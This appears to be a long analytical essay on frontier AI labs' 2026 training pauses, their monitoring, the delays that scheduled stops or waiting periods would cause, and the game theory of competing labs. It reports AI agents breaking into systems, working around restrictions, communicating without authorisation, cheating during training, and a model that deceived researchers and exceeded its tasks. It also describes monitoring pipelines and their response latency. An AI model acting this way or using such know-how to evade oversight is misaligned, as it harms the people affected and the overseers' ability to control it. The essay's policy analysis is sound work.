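Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this case and others in which Claude submitted sensitive forms, exploited a basic software flaw or worked around restrictions. Anthropic judged that these cases caused minimal harm and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins. It notified each government agency involved, began changing its training, and turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

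Scheduled stops would have done little to shorten the delay. Under the example schedule, the average wait from a random time to the next stop is 67 days, only two weeks less than the 81 days that passed. Reviewers would also have had to find one short message in a very large number of transcripts. Continuous monitoring is the right remedy for this kind of fault.

### What a scheduled retrospective adds

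Scheduled reviews are more useful for near misses than for incidents. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew on the same approach had narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the other airline's crew. The regulator then set up a confidential system for reporting near misses. NASA has run it since 1976 so that pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that licenses them.

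Labs have begun to build something similar. After the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that AI companies log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, as The Decoder reported. In September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. A reflection period would give staff time to read such a log in full and look for entries that resemble one another, which is hard to do when they arrive one at a time.

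A review that begins with an incident also tends to miss gradual changes in a model's behaviour. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the Hugging Face attack, it found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication between agents had become more common as the run went on, a trend that a single day's transcripts would not have shown.

In April, before any of the summer's disclosures, Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for about a month because staff were creating environments faster than they could check them. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for repair. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had in some cases wrongly dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false alarms. Anthropic began the freeze in response to known problems rather than on a schedule, but it is the best evidence so far that a lab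 can find many faults by pausing one kind of work to inspect it. The choice of what to inspect also matters, since Anthropic's wider security effort that spring largely overlooked evaluations, where the break-ins took place.

Follow-up actions from earlier reviews need a scheduled check even more than drift does, because nothing alerts staff when one is left unfinished. At each scheduled pause, staff could list every action still open and test a few of those marked complete. For instance, a manager could easily test OpenAI's new rule about who can stop a run by raising a false alarm at three in the morning and timing the response. The US Navy's experience after its 2017 collisions shows that a completed action may not have worked.

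### Reviewing without an incident

Without a concrete event to discuss, a retrospective can easily become vague. For example, people agree that communication should improve, but nobody can say afterwards whether it did. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's research on debriefs included only discussions of specific events, so their results aren't evidence that a general conversation about the last four months would help.

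Staff can take an incident at another lab and search their own lab's records for anything similar. Anthropic found its first three incidents within two days of starting to search for behaviour like that of OpenAI's agents. Amodei has since argued that every frontier lab should act as if the Hugging Face incident "had happened to them". A lab could choose one such case for each reflection period.

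A lab could use a reflection period to audit a fixed sample of past decisions. Before the period begins, someone outside the capability teams would randomly select 60 decisions from the development cycle's records, such as decisions to dismiss a warning, grant an exception to a security rule or restart a run. Reviewers would see only what the decision-maker knew at the time, and would judge each decision before learning how it turned out. Otherwise they would tend to approve bad decisions that ended well. If two people spent three hours on each case, the audit would take 360 hours, or nine working days for a team of five.

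A random sample also includes decisions that went well, which incident reviews rarely examine. If an engineer's shortcut preceded an accident, reviewers can't judge how dangerous the shortcut is without knowing how many other engineers took it safely.

Random sampling usually catches common mistakes but often misses rare ones. If 5% of dismissed warnings were dismissed wrongly, a sample of 60 dismissals would include at least one mistake about 95% of the time. If only one in 1,000 were dismissed wrongly, the chance would be about 6%. The lab should therefore also review the decisions that could do the most harm.

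The audit also depends on what staff write down. The OpenAI team that saw the message board in May might not have thought it was making a decision, so a log of formal decisions could have omitted the sighting. The log has to include odd things that staff noticed but did not act on.

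## The development pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training and testing while their staff investigated the summer's break-ins, and both paused work again in the autumn. Most of this work appears to have resumed by December, although Anthropic has put off its next pretraining run until at least January 2027. The labs often announced a pause only after it had begun, and sometimes after it had ended, so the public record consists largely of their own accounts.

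| Stop | What started it | What stopped | Length | Tasks | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: runs with code or internet tools | Hugging Face attack, July | Frontier models using such tools in research clusters | Varied by workload | Tighter isolation | A finding that the workload could safely resume |
| OpenAI: RL pause | The same attack | RL training of the latest models meant for deployment | Two weeks | Hardening and attacking its own research environments; wider monitoring | None stated |
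| OpenAI: largest RL run | The same security work | One run | Until August 28 | Smaller runs and tests to gather evidence | New safety and security requirements in place |
| OpenAI: limits on Astra | Test results, August | Astra work below a new security standard | Varied by workload | Moving work to secure environments | Meeting the standard |
| OpenAI: September halt | Incidents on government websites | Training of the latest models | No end date reported | Additional safeguards | The company's confidence in them |
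| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Test results, September | Release of one model | Permanent | None stated | None |
| Anthropic: RL and hacking tests | Break-ins found in July | Higher-risk RL environments and some tests of unreleased models | Several weeks; longer for some | Real-time monitoring, stronger isolation | For the last environments, manual review or better monitoring |
| Anthropic: product features | Security effort begun in April | New features in product teams | Varied by team | Security, reliability and privacy work | Security criteria for each team |
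| Anthropic: pretraining delay | Company decision, November | Start of the next pretraining run | At least until January | Safety work by reassigned staff | A date, which may move |

### OpenAI's summer pauses

OpenAI's first step, in July, immediately after the Hugging Face incident, was to stop running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Agents need such tools for much of their training, so the halt probably disrupted daily research more widely than the better-known RL pause. OpenAI restored a limited way of running code "fairly quickly" and then decided about the remaining work case by case.

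OpenAI's posts give the length of the RL pause but not its dates. It must have happened between July 19, when the company learned that its agents were responsible for the attack, and August 18, when it announced the pause in the past tense. However, ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that OpenAI "would pause" some training, as if the pause had not yet happened. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

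OpenAI's explanation of the pause shifted slightly. At the August briefing, the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, its *Path to Astra* (2026) said the pause followed that incident and was meant to harden OpenAI's training infrastructure. The accounts are compatible, but they leave unclear whether the attack alone would have been enough to cause the pause, which matters for predicting what would make OpenAI stop again.

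The other reason was Astra, then an unreleased model. On August 6, OpenAI concluded from new test results that it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" hacking ability. One way for a model to reach that level is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. According to Fortune, the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to pause development at that threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a narrower pause, covering only internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

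Earlier that week, members of OpenAI's technical staff had told a security conference that the company was already slowing its testing while it improved its security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a significant number of workloads involving Astra or hacking research were still waiting on August 18.

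OpenAI held back its largest RL run for longer and restarted it on August 28. If the hold began no earlier than July 19, it lasted at most 40 days. On September 1 the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

By then OpenAI had confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. It ended the delay by releasing the model on September 3, 27 days after announcing the limits. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities at first.

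### What OpenAI did with the time

Much of the work went into monitoring. OpenAI had mainly monitored internal deployment and frontier RL runs, and had not covered some other runs in which models used tools. In the new system, lightweight detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the whole sequence of actions.

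OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces concerning activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so an agent could have about an hour before it is stopped, even if everyone does the job properly. That is much shorter than the agents' attack in July, which went on for days, but a fast program with a stolen password can do a lot in an hour. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes the stop at the end of the second half-hour as automatic, but in OpenAI's August post it depends on the staff who receive the alert.

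OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computing it covers, though the figure varies a great deal between workloads. On a fixed number of chips, that would reduce the monitored work by about a sixth. The specimen schedule would take 10.4% of the year. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a scheduled stop applies to all capability work and the monitoring applies to only some computing. Still, OpenAI has accepted a permanent overhead of roughly this size, which makes it harder to argue that no lab could ever accommodate a regular stop.

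OpenAI also changed its research environments. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable, cut back standing permissions and separated risky workloads from the internet, so that compromising one workload should not be enough to get out of the environment. OpenAI says this work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure for either.

The company then tested Astra for the behaviour that had caused the trouble. It turned the hardest tasks from the hacking test behind the July attack into honeypots, which are traps that tempt a model to break into nearby systems instead of solving its task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break in during 56% of the tests when run without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the older model.

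These improvements are large, but not all of them can be credited to the pause. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running lines of alignment research, some of which began with changes before RL training. The company also designed the honeypots after the attack, so they mainly measure whether Astra repeats a known fault.

### The September halt

On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. In one case, agents found developer keys for Department of Education data but gathered only public information. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Hours after the disclosure, the company halted training of its latest models, Condon (2026) reported for the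 Associated Press in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

There is some doubt about when this halt began and what it covered. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Verge report, gives a start date of September 20. It also lists evaluation and tool use as part of the halt, which would make it broader than the summer's RL pause. Such a summary is weak evidence against a wire report, but if its date is right, OpenAI stopped five days before disclosing the halt.

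The exit condition was looser than the one for the large RL run. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. An outsider can ask for evidence that a network control is working, but confidence is harder to verify, and managers under pressure to restart may become confident too soon.

The incidents happened in the summer, before or around the time OpenAI was strengthening its safeguards. In the weeks before the halt, OpenAI restarted its largest RL run and released its most capable model. A pause triggered by an incident can begin only after someone discovers the incident, which in this case took at least weeks. OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops and other problems emerge, but it has not set dates for future pauses.

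### The model OpenAI did not release

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) gives details from a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. In internal tests, the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks.

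Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model, partly because it stayed within its authorised scope. The next version failed on much the same point. Good behaviour in one model evidently doesn't guarantee good behaviour in the next, even within the same family, so a lab can't treat the safety work from one pause as finished when a new model arrives.

The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected responses from British academics, who mostly welcomed the decision but wanted someone other than OpenAI to check it. Fazl Barez of Oxford warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared does not necessarily remove the cause. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's said the published information did not show how likely this model was to do harm. Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield was more sceptical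 about pacing in general and said that the more companies talk about slowing down, "the less change we see".

I think the last criticism is too harsh in this case. OpenAI did more than talk, since it gave up a product it had been about to sell. But the decision applied to one release and did not halt capability work.

### Anthropic's pauses

In mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its own training for several weeks after the July incidents. That pause was probably still running, or had only just ended, when Anthropic expressed this view.

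A charitable reading is that the earlier argument, as Axios describes it, was about pauses made necessary by advancing capabilities, whereas Anthropic was now describing a response to incidents. The distinction is subtle, though, and a reader in August would hardly have guessed that any of Anthropic's training had stopped.

Anthropic stopped outside testers' hacking evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused RL training of unreleased models in higher-risk environments. It wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the sandboxes, the sealed environments in which agents run. When Anthropic announced these measures, most RL training had resumed, but training in some high-risk environments was still paused pending a manual review or better monitoring tools. Nolan's report describes a pause in "training of unreleased models", which sounds much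 broader than the pause Axios describes.

Anthropic had been moving people to security work since April. Around 150 product engineers joined the security, reliability and privacy teams, pretraining researchers worked on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing new features. Anthropic also blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its previous work. Of all the stops in 2026, this one most clearly tied resuming normal work to finishing the security work, and a lab could use the same rule for a scheduled reflection period. However, it mostly delayed product features rather than research into more capable models.

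Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. This probably took a great deal of effort, but it is hard to tell from the total how much safety improved. One serious flaw can matter more than thousands of minor ones, yet an out-of-date software package and an open route from a training cluster to the internet would each count as one issue.

In November Anthropic went further and postponed its next pretraining run. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei presents these measures as voluntary first steps that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time". Until then, Anthropic can change the terms at any time. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop altogether if it no longer believed safe development was possible.

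### What outsiders could check

Releases are the easiest part to check. Outsiders could see that GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3 and that GPT-6.1 Astra did not come out in October, but they could not see when the RL pause began or ended, or confirm that a workload met the new security standard before staff restarted it. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not provide this confirmation, because its scope excluded OpenAI's planned repairs.

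Measuring a data centre's electricity use, even perfectly, would not have helped much either, because OpenAI's total computing barely fell when it moved its chips from Astra to other models.

A sceptic could also suspect that some pauses are just natural gaps between training runs. Researchers may need months after one pretraining run to settle the design of the next, and a lab that is not ready to start can gain some goodwill by calling the wait a pause.

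OpenAI's wording is consistent with this suspicion. In August it said its largest "planned" RL run was on hold, which suggests that the run had not started, but in September it said it had "restarted" a run it had previously paused, which suggests that the run was already under way. If the run had not started, outsiders can't tell whether it would have been ready any sooner without the pause.

The suspicion fits the Astra limits less well, because computing for Astra's RL work fell sharply once the limits began, which means those chips had been in use until then. But the figures again come from the company itself, and they cover the limits imposed on August 7, not the two-week RL pause.

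Anthropic's pretraining delay is the most open to doubt, because a company that postpones a run from November to January looks the same as one that was never going to be ready before January. The reassignment of more than 100 people is evidence against that explanation, since a lab preparing a pretraining run would normally want them working on it. But it is not conclusive, because researchers could have continued to improve the design while their colleagues were away.

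A lab could answer the suspicion by giving its planned start date to an outsider well before it decides on any delay. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees, who would be well placed to confirm both the original plan and when training begins. A public announcement made at the same time as the delay can't provide that confirmation, even if it is honest.

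Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". He also thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. The pauses were not predictable, and outsiders could verify only a small part of them.

### What has resumed

OpenAI's summer pauses are mostly over. The RL pause ended after two weeks, the largest run restarted in August, and Astra has been on sale since September. Reports of the September halt don't say when it ended. By November 23, OpenAI was bringing a version of GPT-6.2 Sol to ChatGPT users, according to MacRumors (2026), so within about two months the company had resumed preparing and releasing new models, and very probably training them. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*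 argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But it also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", which OpenAI would be unlikely to write during a general halt.

At Anthropic, most of the paused RL training had resumed by early September. The pretraining delay was still in force in early December and will face its first real test in January. If the security and alignment work is unfinished by then, Anthropic will have to decide whether to keep to the date or finish the work first. A scheduled reflection period would have settled this in advance through its exit condition.

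The pauses showed that a frontier lab can suspend important training for two weeks, or hold back a very large run for somewhat longer, and still restart it and release a leading model soon afterwards, which answers one practical objection to scheduled pauses. No lab stopped all capability work at once, so nobody has seen how a whole research organisation would cope with that. None of the stops was scheduled in advance, and they followed break-ins, alarming test results or a decision by management. Roon, a pseudonymous AI commentator whom Nolan quotes, welcomed the summer pauses and added, "Next time let's do it proactively". Nobody yet knows whether a lab would keep to a scheduled stop when nothing has recently gone wrong.

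## How much delay recurring stops and waiting periods produce

A lab that stops for 14 days after every 120 days of work keeps about 90% (120/134) of its former pace. In general, a full stop of R days after every C days of work reduces the pace to C/(C + R) of what it was. A project that needed a year of work would include three stops and finish six weeks late.

A lab on this schedule would take about nine and a half years to fall a year behind where it would have been without the stops. If 18 months of work separated today's models from the most dangerous ones, the four stops in that time would delay those models by eight weeks. To delay them by a year, each stop would have to last about three months.

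### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats every stopped day as a lost day. If researchers return with a backlog of good ideas and make up five of the 14 days, the lab keeps 93% of its pace. If engineers instead lose two more days in each cycle to saving and restarting training runs, the lab keeps 88% of its pace.

New chips probably matter more than either. A lab whose computing power doubles every six months has about 5% more after 14 days, and can use the extra to catch up. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a lab in this position. The model runs from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, this takes 18 months at full speed, and quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles the speed of research.

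Gan's equations imply that a year-long pause at the start would delay the end of this period by only about five months, because the lab would resume with four times as much computing power. Four 14-day stops, totaling 56 days, would delay the end by about 37 days. The lab would catch up gradually, so milestones just after a pause would still arrive late by its full length.

Growth in computing power also shortens the delay from a steady slowdown. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates that halving the share of computing power used for capability research would delay the final milestone by 4.1 months, compared with 7.5 months if computing power did not grow.

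After a full stop, a lab's models are as good at research as they were before, so the delay in days does not grow by itself. But when self-improvement accelerates progress, each day of delay represents more progress. If the pace doubles, a lab two weeks behind is missing what used to be four weeks of progress, which matters if a rival kept going.

### How fast progress runs now

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it used to.

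The main evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and that date (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other labs' models, and that it may not apply to messier real-world work.

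METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check this estimate well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

If the central estimate of a twofold acceleration is right, a lab that stopped for 14 days in every 134 would still progress about 1.8 times as fast as it did before October 2025. Even if the true acceleration were only 1.3 times, the lab would still progress faster than it did before. To cancel out a twofold acceleration, the lab would have to stop for as long as it worked, such as 120 days on and 120 days off.

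The acceleration may also continue. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if it compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's figures that AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance by November. They have not settled on why their forecasts missed this. The same group's model produced the best-known estimates of what a waiting period would achieve.

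### What a waiting period slows

The law Amodei proposed in November 2026 would initially set the waiting period at 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. He wanted a way to distinguish ordinary uses of AI in research, such as writing code to filter data, from a future in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding. Anthropic adopted its own 14-day version as an experiment.

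Amodei compared the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The comparison fits because capability research continues with the previous model during the wait, so the lab loses only the extra speed the new model would have added to that research.

If each new model made research 50% faster than the last one did, researchers would do about as much in 14 days with the old model as in nine days with the new one. A 14-day wait before using each new model would therefore delay research by nearly five days per generation, or 28 days over six generations. A 60-day wait would delay it by 20 days per generation and 120 days in all, provided that each wait ended before a newer model arrived. If each model made research only 20% faster, six 14-day waits would delay it by 14 days in total.

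These illustrative numbers show why a wait can delay a distant milestone by longer than the wait itself, even though research never stops. The total delay depends on how many generations of models come before the milestone and how much each one helps with research.

### How long the delays would be

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much these waits would delay two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. The second is top-expert-dominating AI, which could automate nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's takeoff model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

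| Waiting period | Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland) | Top-expert-dominating AI (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The estimates differ mainly because they are for different milestones. More generations of models come before superintelligence than before a superhuman AI researcher, so there is more time for the lost speed to add up. The two sets of estimates are consistent, but this is weak confirmation because both come from versions of one model. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, and a figure such as 126 days looks more precise than any forecast of this kind can be.

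Lifland's estimate for the longer wait also assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Amodei's proposed law would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities". Unless the law counted small improvements together, a lab could release many of them, none significant on its own, and use each in research immediately. The delay would then be shorter than the table suggests.

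Neither wait comes close to producing the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, as Gould and Bostock point out. In their results, each day of waiting produces about 2.6 days of delay with a 14-day wait, but only about 2.1 with a 60-day wait. At the 60-day rate, a year's delay would require a wait of at least six months, and probably longer because the rate falls as waits lengthen. This is probably because a lab that progresses more slowly has less to gain from each new model, and so loses less by waiting for it.

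A different model gives less delay relative to the length of the wait. In the scenario from Gan's paper on risk ceilings, researchers would have to use AI models from 21 months earlier to delay any milestone by as much as a year. That wait is longer than the whole 18-month period it is meant to slow, so it can't be compared directly with a 60-day wait, but it does show how much the result depends on the model used.

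Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay has a much smaller estimated effect, because research and development continue and the postponement happens only once. In Lifland's model, it delays dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. On this estimate, a 14-day wait that applied throughout takeoff would delay them several times as long as a single six-week postponement.

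Forecasts of when the milestones will arrive vary by far more than any of these delays. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, adapted the AI Futures Project's model to separate two kinds of research judgement. The first is predicting which results from small experiments will hold at a larger scale, and the second is telling whether an improvement on a test reflects something of real value, which is harder to check and so harder to train. Top-expert-dominating AI arrives in June 2027 if models improve at both equally fast, and in February 2029 if they improve at the second only a sixth as fast.

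If a lab began its first 120-day cycle in January 2027, it would stop once before June, for a delay of 14 days, and five times before February 2029, for a total delay of 70 days. A calendar schedule therefore produces the least delay when progress is fastest, which is when delay is most needed. In a takeoff lasting only a few months, Anthropic's 14-day wait could well cause more delay than a 14-day full stop, because the wait applies to each new model and the stop comes only once every 134 days.

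### Idle chips and reassigned chips

A full stop frees the chips used for capability research, and leaving them idle is expensive. According to Gan's paper on allocating computing power, Anthropic reports that it buys most of its computing power under multi-year commitments, so it would have to keep paying for idle chips. Gan assumes that a lab uses half its computing power for capability research. If such a lab left that half idle for 10.4% of the year, it would waste about 5.2% of its computing budget, or $520 million for every $10 billion it spends on computing. The cost may be higher. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at most 27% to 38% of its computing spending goes to serving paying customers, which leaves well over half for research and other internal uses.

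How a lab uses the chips instead also affects how much it learns about safety. In Gan's scenario, safety research uses 5% of the computing power and customers use 45%. Half of what the lab normally learns about safety comes from sources that need no dedicated computing, such as studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the computing power used for safety research.

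If a lab pauses capability research and leaves that research's chips idle, it learns about safety at the usual speed. If it gives them to safety research, that research has eleven times its usual computing power, but the lab learns only 2.16 times as fast because the speed depends partly on the square root of computing power. If the lab instead gives all its chips to customers, including those that safety research was using, it learns half as fast as usual.

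Gan uses an AI Futures Project forecast of a 75% chance of irreversible loss of human control if development continues at full speed. A 12-month pause at the start, with safety research keeping its usual share, cuts this to 40%. Gan set the productivity of safety research to produce the 40% figure, so it is an input. Moving the idle chips to safety research cuts the risk to 15%. If all the chips serve customers, the risk is about 57% under Gan's formula.

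Under the same formula, a single 14-day pause at the start lowers the risk from 75% to 73.6% if the chips are idle and to 72% if they are used for safety research. The larger reduction assumes that safety researchers could make good use of eleven times their normal computing power for two weeks, which they probably could not. Nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides, and many forecasters put the risk far below 75%, so the comparison between uses of the chips is more informative than the percentages.

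It suggests that a lab should rarely leave chips idle. Safety researchers could keep their usual share and take whatever more they can use within the limits of the reflection period, and customers could have the rest. Some chips might still be idle, because customers may not want much extra computing power for two weeks every four months. The lab could offer this spare computing power cheaply for jobs that can wait.

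Gan also finds that earlier pauses are worth more, because what researchers learn protects every later model. After about month 16 of the 18, a pause with safety research at its usual share increases the risk, because the existing model is by then dangerous to keep running and little development remains for new knowledge to protect. On the specimen schedule, the fourth stop would begin in month 17. The calculation assumes that the danger ends when the 18 months do, so it isn't a strong reason to cancel that stop. If the danger continues, knowledge gained at the last stop remains useful.

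### Is a 14-day wait worth having?

Häggström thinks Anthropic's offer is so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic could no longer stop its AI from taking control. He also assumes that nothing progresses during each wait and that no backlog builds up. Six waits of 14 days would then add 84 days of delay.

Häggström calls these assumptions optimistic, and the other estimates support him. Research continues during the wait, so the delay would be closer to the four or five weeks in the table. But his main objection is that Anthropic has better options, including giving up the project. He also criticises Amodei for being unwilling to adopt the longer wait without guarantees that competitors will do the same.

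Lifland also wants a much greater slowdown, but he considers the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and sees value in practising the technique. Anthropic will have to decide which models advance the frontier, keep its agents from switching to a new model automatically, and judge whether a given task counts as capability research. It is better to discover the difficulties during a two-week wait than during a three-month wait required by law.

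Practice is a good reason for a short wait only at first. Anthropic could make the experiment more useful by measuring how much faster its research runs once the new model becomes available. If the difference is small, even a 60-day wait would achieve little, and the lab would need to restrict something else. If the difference is large, Anthropic would have strong evidence for a longer wait.

### Delay and better review

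In one of Gan's calculations, a lab improves safety without delaying any milestone. It moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, and leaves capability research unchanged. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, and customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months.

Delay can be harmful if safety research produces nothing useful, because slowing capability research then mostly means that people are exposed to each dangerous model for longer. Gan calculates that in this case the 21-month lag on research models would raise the chance of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points. A real lab would presumably learn something in that time, but it can't assume that delay alone reduces the risk.

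The 14-day wait may be more useful for review than for delay. If testers find on day 10 that a new model has been hiding mistakes in its code, the model will not yet have written any code for its successor's training. Without the wait, engineers would have ten days of its work to find and check. None of the delay estimates include this benefit. But a waiting period doesn't require anyone to run tests, so Anthropic would get the benefit only if it assigned people to run them.

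Scheduled stops have the opposite weakness. They come with set review tasks, but each review has more to cover when progress speeds up. If METR is right that the pace has doubled, labs now make as much progress in 120 days as they used to make in 240. A lab could stop for 14 days after every 60 to keep the same amount of progress per review, or still stop after every 120 days but give reviewers 28 days. Either change would lower its pace from 90% to 81% of what it would be without stops.

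## How competition wears down a planned stop

A lab that works at 90% of its former pace loses ground to any rival that still works at 100%. If both labs stop, neither gains on the other and both get their reviews. But each might do even better by skipping its stop while the other keeps to the schedule. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the whole industry in those terms.

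### A game between two labs

Suppose two equally capable labs each decide every 134 days whether to stop for two weeks or carry on. The payoffs below are invented, and each pair lists lab A's first.

| | B stops | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A carries on | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B stops, A gets 3 for stopping and 4 for carrying on. If B carries on, A gets 0 for stopping and 1 for carrying on. A does better by carrying on in either case, and the same is true for B. Both therefore carry on and get 1 each, though they would have gotten 3 each if both had stopped.

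Labs that face the same choice repeatedly have a reason to stop on schedule. Suppose each lab stops on schedule until it sees the other carry on, then never stops again. Let w be the weight a lab gives to the next round compared with this one, so that a payoff two rounds away counts for w². A lab that always stops gets 3 + 3w + 3w² + …, or 3/(1 − w). A lab that carries on gets 4 now and 1 in every later round, or 4 + w/(1 − w). Stopping is at least as good when w is at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or 1/3.

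How easy that condition is to meet depends on the payoffs. If being the only lab to carry on were worth 10, because the winner would take most of the market, w would have to be at least (10 − 3)/(10 − 1), or about 0.78.

The calculation also assumes that cheating is detected immediately. If B takes k rounds to notice, A receives 4 in each of them before its payoff drops to 1, and stopping is worthwhile for A only if w raised to the power k is at least 1/3. With k = 3, w must be at least 0.69. The specimen schedule has 2.7 stops a year, so a lab that learned about its rival's stops only from an annual report would take roughly three rounds to notice cheating.

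Those weights are easier to judge as lengths of time. If w is simply the chance that the race continues for another round, the expected number of rounds left, counting the current one, is 1/(1 − w). Labs that notice cheating at once need to expect at least 1.5 rounds, or about seven months of racing, while those that take three rounds to notice need to expect 3.3, or just over 14 months.

Cooperation is harder to sustain when both labs know when the race will end. Neither lab risks any future cooperation by skipping the last stop, so both skip it. They then have no reason to keep the stop before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier stop. Real labs don't know the end date, so their cooperation would not collapse in such an orderly way. But in one forecast mentioned earlier, AI will be able to automate nearly all white-collar work by June 2027, about a cycle and a half away.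 A lab that believed this forecast would have little reason to keep stopping, even if its rival could see everything it did.

Suppose the other payoffs stay the same, but a lab that carries on while its rival stops gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because its managers fear an accident of their own more than they value a fortnight's gain. Each lab then prefers to do whatever the other does. A lab should expect to do better by stopping if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to stop. The labs no longer need to punish cheating, because neither wants to cheat, but each has to be fairly confident that the other will stop.

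Nobody knows which game the labs are playing. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, which, according to Axios, acknowledges that no lab can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". That is true in both games, since a lab that stops alone gets 0 in each. The games differ in whether a lab would carry on if it were sure its rivals had stopped, and no lab has yet been in that position.

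### How long a lead lasts

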